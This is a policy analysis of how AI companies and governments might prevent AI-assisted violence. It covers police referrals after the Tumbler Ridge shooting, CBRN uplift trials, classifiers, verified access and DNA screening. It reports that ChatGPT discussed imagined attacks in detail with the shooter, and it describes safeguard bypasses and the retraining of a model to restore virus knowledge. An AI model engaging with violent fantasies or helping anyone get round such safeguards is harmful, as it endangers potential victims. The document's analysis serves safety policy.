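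Services for people drawn to violence are scarcer. Life After Hate, a US charity founded by former white supremacists, helps people leave the violent far right, and EXIT-Deutschland does similar work in Germany. British counter-terrorism police run a support line, ACT Early, mainly for worried relatives and friends. Most such services cover one country and specialise in ideological extremism, so they would be a poor match for a boy who wants revenge on his school. A suicide helpline might suit him better, since many lone attackers are suicidal, but its staff may have little training in assessing a threat to others.

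Technology companies have tried redirecting people before. In 2016 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism, showed advertisements to people who searched for Islamic State material. The advertisements linked to videos that undermined the group's claims. Over eight weeks the pilot reached about 320,000 people, who watched roughly half a million minutes of video. Facebook later began directing people who searched for white supremacist terms to Life After Hate. The companies could count clicks and viewing time, but these do not show whether anyone gave up violence.

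There are better figures for a programme against a different crime. From March 2022, the British version of Pornhub showed a warning to users whose searches suggested they wanted sexual images of children, along with a simple chatbot that offered them Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. In about 18 months, the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to around 68 calls and online chats with the helpline, or one for every 41,000 appearances. Evaluators at the University of Tasmania also found that such searches became less common during the trial, so the warning may have influenced far more people than the helpline did.

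OpenAI is now adopting a similar approach. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. For violence, its recent changes focus more on stopping the conversation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

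Ending a chat is sensible if the model has been reinforcing the user's fixation, but it may also end the only conversation in which he was talking about what he wanted to do. A message naming a suitable service would be easy to add. Judging by the Pornhub figures, very few people would contact the service, though a few might be in a temporary crisis, when help matters most.

Users may accept help from a friend more readily than from a helpline. In April 2026, OpenAI said that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. In rare cases of acute distress, it may already notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, without showing them the conversation. A person who already planned to kill would be unlikely to name a contact, but a lonely person might name one months before he had any such plan.

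### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most closely examined failure to warn the police happened in Canada. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

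OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over discussions of gun violence in June 2025, about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the company's safety staff wanted to alert the police. The company decided not to, and said after the attack that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT.

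Her conversations with the chatbot have become public mainly through Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the chat history. He reported that the accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage or pushed back, but at other times it discussed imagined attacks in detail. Her last exchanges with it, on the day of the shooting, were about earlier attacks on schools. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

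OpenAI has since changed its referral rules and improved its detection of banned users who return. The company says if it discovered the first account today, it would report it to the police. Last spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so.

A report might not have prevented the shooting. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had already visited the home several times over concerns about mental health, and had once taken away guns but later returned them to their lawful owner. But learning that someone in the house was fantasising about gun violence could have given officers a reason to check again for weapons. As in the Southport case, facts that seemed inconclusive separately would have been more alarming together.

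Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected these arguments on 3 December 2026, as CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

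The ruling determines what the public may read but leaves open whether OpenAI was negligent, whether ChatGPT's replies contributed to the killings, and whether the company had a legal duty to warn anyone.

### What leads to a police referral

OpenAI uses automated systems to flag worrying conversations and behaviour. Trained reviewers then look at each flagged case, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it to specialists, who investigate further and assess the level of risk using structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

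The main change since Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI's criteria now allow for a user who may be dangerous despite never mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. This fits research on past attackers, who rarely make a direct threat. The word "imminent" remains a problem because a risk can be serious without being immediate. The eight months between the ban and the shooting would have been long enough for police or doctors to intervene.

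OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so nobody outside the company can tell how many cases involved possible mass harm or how the police responded. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

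These referrals are separate from official requests for user data, which the authorities initiate. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests.

For a service of this size, 200 is a small number. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users early in 2026, so at this rate OpenAI would report roughly one user in a million each year. Prevent receives nearly 10,000 referrals a year from a population of under 70 million, more than 100 times the rate. Part of the gap may arise because Prevent has a wider purpose, and because a teacher who knows a pupil can judge a remark better than a stranger reading a transcript. The comparison still suggests that OpenAI reports only the most alarming cases it finds.

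The number of attacks this prevents depends on what share of the people OpenAI reports would otherwise have attacked, which OpenAI has not published. If the share is one in 100 and the police stop half of those attacks, 800 referrals a year would prevent four attacks a year. If the share is one in 1,000, they would prevent one attack every two and a half years.

The company has not published how many reviewers it has either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If that is right, lowering the threshold for referrals would do little good without more staff, because reviewers would reach dangerous conversations too late.

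ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) summarises letters that 21 American prosecutors sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to buy a gun without a background check. Under their proposals, if a user shows an interest in guns together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot would enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo. Human reviewers would read high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Companies would also publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them continually.

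The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it can change this practice when it likes. A legal duty would be harder to abandon. It would also give companies a reason to report doubtful cases to protect themselves.

### Missed cases, false alarms and privacy

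Tumbler Ridge is one of several attacks in which a company might have noticed warning signs. ASIS describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas that January had also consulted ChatGPT. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths.

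These cases show that warnings exist in chat logs, but not how well a company could pick them out. Among hundreds of millions of users, even an excellent detector would flag mostly harmless people, for the same reason that screening a whole country does. Novelists, history students and frightened parents all ask about massacres. Some people have unwanted thoughts of hurting others, which distress them because they do not want to act. Sending police could be a terrible response to such a person's first attempt to talk about these thoughts.

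Companies can act on weak evidence more safely if the response is mild. A chatbot that becomes more cautious about weapons after several worrying messages barely inconveniences a novelist who sent them for research. OpenAI is introducing this kind of limit and also restricting detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. The second measure may reduce imitation, as less detailed news coverage might. Telling the police has much more serious consequences, so it needs stronger evidence. Contacting a mental health crisis team, which the prosecutors mention as an alternative, would be a sensible choice for many cases in between.

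In 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private, as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported. This is a reasonable way to protect people who are a danger only to themselves, but suicidal despair and a wish to kill others often occur together in people who commit mass shootings. A reviewer who classifies each case as either self-harm or a threat to others could easily miss that a suicidal user is also a danger to other people.

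Human review reduces users' privacy even when nobody calls the police. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. The complaint is about review in general, not only the search for violent users. It is still hard to reconcile with the criticism that OpenAI has too few people reading dangerous conversations, since reviewing more chats would help find attackers but would also expose more of other people's private information.

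The risk of political misuse applies here too. Millar (2026), in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, warns that governments could target dissidents or minorities with AI tools meant to find people at risk of extremism. A company that searches only for plans to hurt people creates less of this risk than one that searches for extreme opinions.

If users expect a company to report them, some will stop confiding in its chatbot. Therapists have faced this problem since 1976, when the Supreme Court of California ruled in the Tarasoff case that they must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating them. A single comparison of state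 laws is not conclusive, and a chatbot is much less able to help than a therapist, so discouraging users from confiding in one may do less harm. But the finding suggests that more reporting may not always reduce violence.

### Users who move to another model

A user who fears exposure can also switch to another AI tool. Tech Against Terrorism's cases involve at least 11 different tools, so people who want this kind of help can turn to more than one company. If a model is open-weight and runs on the user's own computer, no reviewer will see the conversation. A company that bans a user may also become unable to monitor him, unless it can recognise him when he returns.

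Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a monitored chatbot and the company reports 30 of them. Stricter monitoring would let it report 45%, but might cause some of them to leave. If 10 leave, the company reports about 40 of the remaining 90. If 40 leave, it reports only 27 of the remaining 60. Stricter monitoring leads to more reports as long as fewer than a third of them leave.

Many would-be attackers would probably stay with the service they already use. People tend to use whatever is familiar, and many attackers take little care to conceal their plans. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, she went back to ChatGPT. Companies could also reduce the incentive to leave by sharing information about the most dangerous banned users, although an innocent person banned by mistake would then lose access to other services too.

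Tech Against Terrorism recommends safeguards in how developers evaluate and distribute open models, rather than a ban. These safeguards might keep some dangerous material out of a model, but they cannot alert anyone to a particular user. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) also argues that safety work should better reflect how violent people use AI in practice. If most violent people use popular chatbots with little attempt at secrecy, monitoring by a few large companies could cover much of the danger from shootings and stabbings.

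Someone who wants to kill thousands or millions of people would give reviewers more chances to notice him if he spent months asking a model for help. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse. However, someone patient enough for such a project is also more likely than an impulsive teenager to learn which models nobody monitors, and to accept a less capable one to keep his plans secret.

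## What capability controls achieve, and how uplift is measured

Capability controls can work without anyone recognising the attacker, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon refuses everybody. Monitoring for dangerous users, by contrast, requires an AI company to notice the right conversation and judge it correctly. How much harm the controls prevent depends on how much the model would have helped the attacker and on what he does instead. Most of the research concerns weapons that could kill from a hundred to millions of people. Controls on expert knowledge matter much less for shootings and stabbings, which take little expertise.

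### How an uplift evaluation works

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should measure uplift directly, by testing what people can do with a model, and rely less on how well the model answers test questions. The usual method is a safer version of Karnofsky's ideal experiment. Researchers choose a task and a type of attacker, recruit people who fit the description, and have them write a plan or do harmless laboratory work, some with AI and some without. Experts then grade the results without knowing who had the model. There are two ways to express the difference:

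relative uplift = share who succeed with AI / share who succeed without it

absolute uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it

If AI raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, relative uplift is threefold, but only two more people in every 1,000 succeed. An increase from 30% to 60% is only a twofold relative uplift, but it means 300 more people in every 1,000 succeed.

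*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest evaluations of this kind, which Amazon ran on a model before its release. The 527 participants had little or no relevant education, and they wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without AI, then revised their plans with it on a second day. Another planned only without AI, and a third had AI from the start. This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality rose by at least a tenth of its scale in both new and revised plans, and the rise was unlikely to be due to chance.

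Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in a second test the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Experts had rated 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, depending on the type of weapon. Since most types of plan did not improve materially, an expert-sounding answer is weak evidence of uplift. But the standard was also strict, because a model that greatly improved existing plans without helping anyone start a new one would not have met it.

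### Trials in the laboratory and at the computer

Nobody carried out Amazon's plans, so the experts had to judge whether they would work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill instead. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which procedures or materials to use. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

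Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would normally want about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

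For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. Among those with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. AI users still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials.

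AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so people with more practice could probably get better results. The study was small, and only ten people took the written tests. But its participants used models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, which suggests that the physical work, more than the quality of the models, kept uplift low in the laboratory.

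### What has changed as models have improved

The earliest controlled trials found little uplift. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which could have been due to chance. By 2025, Anthropic's small trials had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

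Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold but not the higher one, and said its judgement about the higher threshold was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

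Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below the higher threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two research exercises from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. In one exercise 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports people had produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

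These figures are good evidence that the model saves skilled people time, but they are based on estimates and opinions rather than comparisons with a control group. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants Anthropic to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments. The last request is reasonable because a company that assesses its own model has a commercial interest in the result.

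The laboratory trial is therefore out of date as a guide to current models, and nobody has published one of similar size using the models of late 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because unwritten laboratory know-how is a smaller barrier than people think. They suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

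### Why uplift is hard to measure

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in running uplift studies and identifies nine problems. Perhaps the hardest to solve is that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives are very different. Amazon gave its participants a page about a fictional attacker's life and how he had come to want to kill. It is unclear which way the difference in motives biases the results. A fanatic might work harder than a volunteer, but a disturbed loner might never manage to attend at least 35 of 39 sessions, as 128 of the 153 people in the laboratory trial did.

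Researchers can also test only a few of the ways someone might attack, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Skill with AI varies between participants and improves with practice, so a novice who gains nothing today might succeed after six months of using chatbots. Hong and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving every participant four hours of training, but a determined attacker could get much more practice than that.

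A company may update its model halfway through a study, leaving researchers unsure which version they tested. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. People in the control group may also use AI secretly. Hong and colleagues blocked it on participants' laptops and on the network, and only four of the 76 people without AI later admitted to occasional use. When companies publish their results, they often leave out basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

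The choice of comparison matters more as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either a new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which was already available. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam would add. But if every company compares its model with the previous one, each increase may look small while the total grows, which one of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed called a "boiling frog" problem. If ten models in a row each raised the chance of success by 10% over the last, the chance would end up 2.6 times as high as at the start, even though every trial might have failed to detect a significant difference.

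Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, drew the more radical conclusion from a pilot study that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and stop testing whether uplift occurred. The laboratory trial supports part of their argument, because its record of intermediate steps was more informative than its main result. However, a company still has to decide whether to release a model, and a detailed description with no threshold makes it easy for the company to justify whichever decision it prefers.

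### Success per person is only part of the risk

Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only the chance of success per attempt, which is one term in the earlier formula for expected harm. Researchers choose the number of participants and tell them what to attempt, so a trial does not measure how many people outside it want to cause mass harm or would try to.

Suppose AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the laboratory estimate. If the number of attempts stays the same, expected successes rise by a factor of 1.4. If the AI also doubles the number of attempts by convincing more people that an attack is worth trying, expected successes rise by a factor of 2.8. The trial would still give 1.4, even if there were no would-be attackers, because it doesn't measure the number of attempts.

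Averages can also mislead, because a few highly capable attackers may account for most of the danger. A trial in which 5% of novices succeed doesn't show whether AI would have helped a patient chemistry graduate with a year to work on the task.

### Refusals and classifiers

Companies usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI lists its defences against cyberattacks as training the model to refuse, classifiers, and later analysis to detect and disrupt misuse. A classifier is a separate program that examines requests or answers and can block them. Misuse detected later may lead to a ban or, in serious cases, a report to the police. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers passed risky questions to a weaker model, so users still got an answer but not the best one available.

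These safeguards work best against people who ask directly and give up easily. That probably includes many impulsive or unskilled would-be attackers, who would otherwise gain the most from an expert adviser. The safeguards are weaker against someone who spreads questions over many innocent-looking conversations or copies a bypass that a more skilled person has found. Outside tests in 2026 still found gaps in leading models' safeguards, and one bypass led to US export controls on Anthropic's best models until the company trained a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

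In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This is worrying, though the participants were answering test questions, many of which a biology student might ask. A more useful study would give one group a model with its safeguards and another group the same model without them. Amazon's second test comes closest to this design, because it examined the model before and after the company strengthened its protections.

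### Verified users and limited release

A company can also reserve a less restricted version of its most capable model for verified users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

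Verification stops people who cannot show a legitimate reason for access, which would exclude nearly all the isolated, unskilled attackers whom AI might make dangerous. It is much less useful against insiders. Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check of his employer and qualifications. A group with money could also set up a company that looks genuine, and a criminal could steal a verified user's account.

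A company can go further and withhold a model from everyone except a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This stops even skilled outsiders from using it, unless they steal the model's files. But it also deprives most legitimate users of the model, and the protection lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks affect anyone who needs to buy such DNA, whichever AI model they use, including open-weight models. They don't stop someone who already has access to a pathogen, as Ivins did, or who has chosen a different kind of weapon.

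Screening is also only as effective as the least careful supplier's checks. Rey Edison and colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of a dangerous virus in an FBI-approved test. Chan and colleagues add that much of the screening software looks for similarity to known hazards, so it can miss AI-designed sequences that do the same thing but look different, and that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines.

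Better software can reduce the first of these weaknesses. Researchers led by Microsoft showed in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening, and worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The law has to address suppliers that do not screen at all, because companies that screen lose business to those that don't if customers dislike delays.

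### Blocking misuse and blocking use

Every control also affects people who mean no harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They argue that restricting a capability is justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to restrict it.

Whether a filter is worth its cost depends heavily on the severity of the harm it prevents. Suppose a filter stops one would-be attacker for every 100,000 harmless users it blocks, and each harmless user loses $10 worth of time. Stopping the attacker then costs $1 million. That is too much to spend on preventing a $10,000 fraud. But if the attacker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the same $1 million prevents 1,000 expected deaths.

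Anthropic has had to adjust this balance publicly. Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some of those sessions were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. Narrowing the restriction to the most dangerous subjects fits Anderljung and Hazell's advice, though it leaves most of the burden on virologists and toxicologists.

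Better technology can also improve safety and usefulness together. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But a student and an attacker may still ask exactly the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart by the wording.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restrictions on a closed model lose much of their value once people can download an equally capable one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In another estimate, from October 2025, Epoch combined many benchmarks and put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in December 2026.

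The gap between open and closed models may be smaller for dangerous knowledge than for other abilities. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Specialised biological tools are also often open. Chan and colleagues cite a review of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

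Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest amount of the missing ability. Leaving out data may therefore stop novices who don't know how to retrain a model, but probably not a competent team.

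By these estimates, restricting a closed model delays access to its abilities by a few months to a year. This delay can still be valuable if governments and companies use it to improve DNA screening or vaccines. It is much less valuable if nothing else changes, because would-be attackers get the same help a little later.

### Forecasts of risk with and without controls

The best-known attempt to estimate the effect of controls is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell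 to 0.4% if governments also made DNA screening compulsory and developers kept such models closed and made their safeguards harder to bypass.

On these figures, controls would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. A fall from 1.5% to 0.4% would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. But "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so not all of the risk comes from would-be attackers. The forecast also depends on developers keeping capable models closed, and open-weight models make that doubtful.

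There is also reason to distrust the size of the increase. Most of the experts badly underestimated how fast AI was improving. They thought it would not match the virologists until after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. Hong's novices used models of about that generation and were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people without them. This suggests that a model with a high test score adds less to the risk from novices than the experts assumed, although the forecast also covers skilled people, who may gain more.

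### What blocked attackers do instead

A control prevents little harm if everyone it blocks finds an equally good substitute. The best evidence on this kind of substitution, called displacement, comes from research on suicide. In the early 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually replaced it with gas that did not, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) traced what happened to suicides in England and Wales.

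| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If the whole increase in suicides by other methods came from people switching from gas, about 14% of those who would have died by gas died another way. Many suicidal crises are short, so removing a method that was in every kitchen gave people time to recover. Someone who has spent a year planning a massacre is more likely to look for a substitute, so the share of such attackers who would switch methods is probably far higher than 14%.

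Australia's gun laws are a closer comparison, since they concern killings with up to tens of victims. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the country banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings that killed at least five victims in the 18 years before the law and none in the next two decades. Chance or a wider decline in violence may explain part of the change. The law also has not prevented every mass shooting, and two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025.

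Rules on the ingredients of explosives have a more mixed record. When Britain restricted some of them in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, the IRA found substitutes and went on bombing for another two decades. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, registered a farming business so that his purchases would look normal. But such controls can expose a less careful buyer. The same year, a chemical supplier in North Carolina reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and the FBI arrested him before he had built a bomb.

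What matters is both how many people switch and how dangerous the substitute is. If d is the share of blocked attackers who switch, and r is the expected harm of the substitute as a fraction of the original, then:

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × r

Suppose a control blocks people from a biological attack with 1,000 expected deaths per attempt. If all of them turn to shootings with ten expected deaths, r is 0.01 and the control still prevents 99% of the harm. But if 80% of them switch to an open-weight model that is 90% as useful for the same attack, the control prevents only 28%. Displacement to another AI model therefore weakens these controls much more than displacement to guns. DNA screening avoids this weakness because someone who changes models still has to get past the same suppliers' screening.

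## How the two approaches work together

Economists call two measures complements if each increases the benefit of the other, and substitutes if each reduces it. Measures that aren't complements can still both be worth taking. Prevention and capability controls can be either complements or substitutes, depending on how attacks cause harm and how likely they are to succeed.

Where every attack adds its own harm, as shootings do, they are substitutes. If prevention cuts the number of would-be attackers by a share x, and controls cut the chance of success by a share y, then:

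remaining harm = (1 − x)(1 − y) × original harm

Suppose attacks would otherwise kill 100 people a year. Without controls, halving the number of would-be attackers saves 50 lives a year. If controls have already halved the chance that an attack succeeds, halving the number of attackers saves 25 more. Together the two measures save 75 lives, more than either would alone. Prevention halves the remaining deaths in both cases, but the same spending on it saves fewer lives when a government already has good controls.

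### When one success would be a catastrophe

The answer can change if the first successful attack would do most of the damage. Let λ be the expected number of successes in some period, which is the number of would-be attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success. If that chance is small and people act independently, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − e^(−λ)

| Expected successes (λ) | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the pool | Fall in percentage points |
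|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

When λ is 10, halving the pool of would-be attackers achieves almost nothing. Controls that made success seven times less likely would reduce λ to about 1.4, and halving the pool would then have 37 times the benefit. The two approaches are complements in the strict sense until λ falls to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, where the benefit of halving the pool peaks. Below that, stronger controls make prevention less valuable, as they do for shootings.

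Current estimates of the risk are well below the peak. The forecasters put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% a year, given very capable AI, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.015. If every such epidemic were deliberate, halving the pool would lower the yearly chance by about 0.75 percentage points without controls, and by 0.2 points with the controls they considered. Even over 50 years, λ would reach only about 0.75. The approaches would become complements if mass killing became so easy that several people could be expected to succeed, as in Bostrom's scenario of homemade nuclear bombs. Prevention would then have little chance of averting a catastrophe unless controls were already in place.

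### How far the pool would have to shrink

If AI multiplies every would-be attacker's chance of success by k, and nothing else changes, expected harm returns to its old level only if the pool shrinks by:

1 − 1/k

Offsetting a tenfold increase in the chance of success would therefore require a 90% cut in the number of would-be attackers. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the cut would have to be 95%. The laboratory trial's central estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If the same increase applied to a whole attack, a 29% cut would offset it.

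The evidence on prevention does not support reductions of that size. Suppose casework reached 20% of all would-be attackers and persuaded half of them to give up violence. The pool would shrink by 10%, enough to offset an 11% rise in the chance of success. Even this is optimistic, because no study has shown that casework prevents terrorist attacks. Becoming a Man, the Chicago school programme, nearly halved participants' arrests for violent crime while it ran. If an equally effective programme reached every would-be attacker in the world, it would offset at most a doubling of the chance of success.

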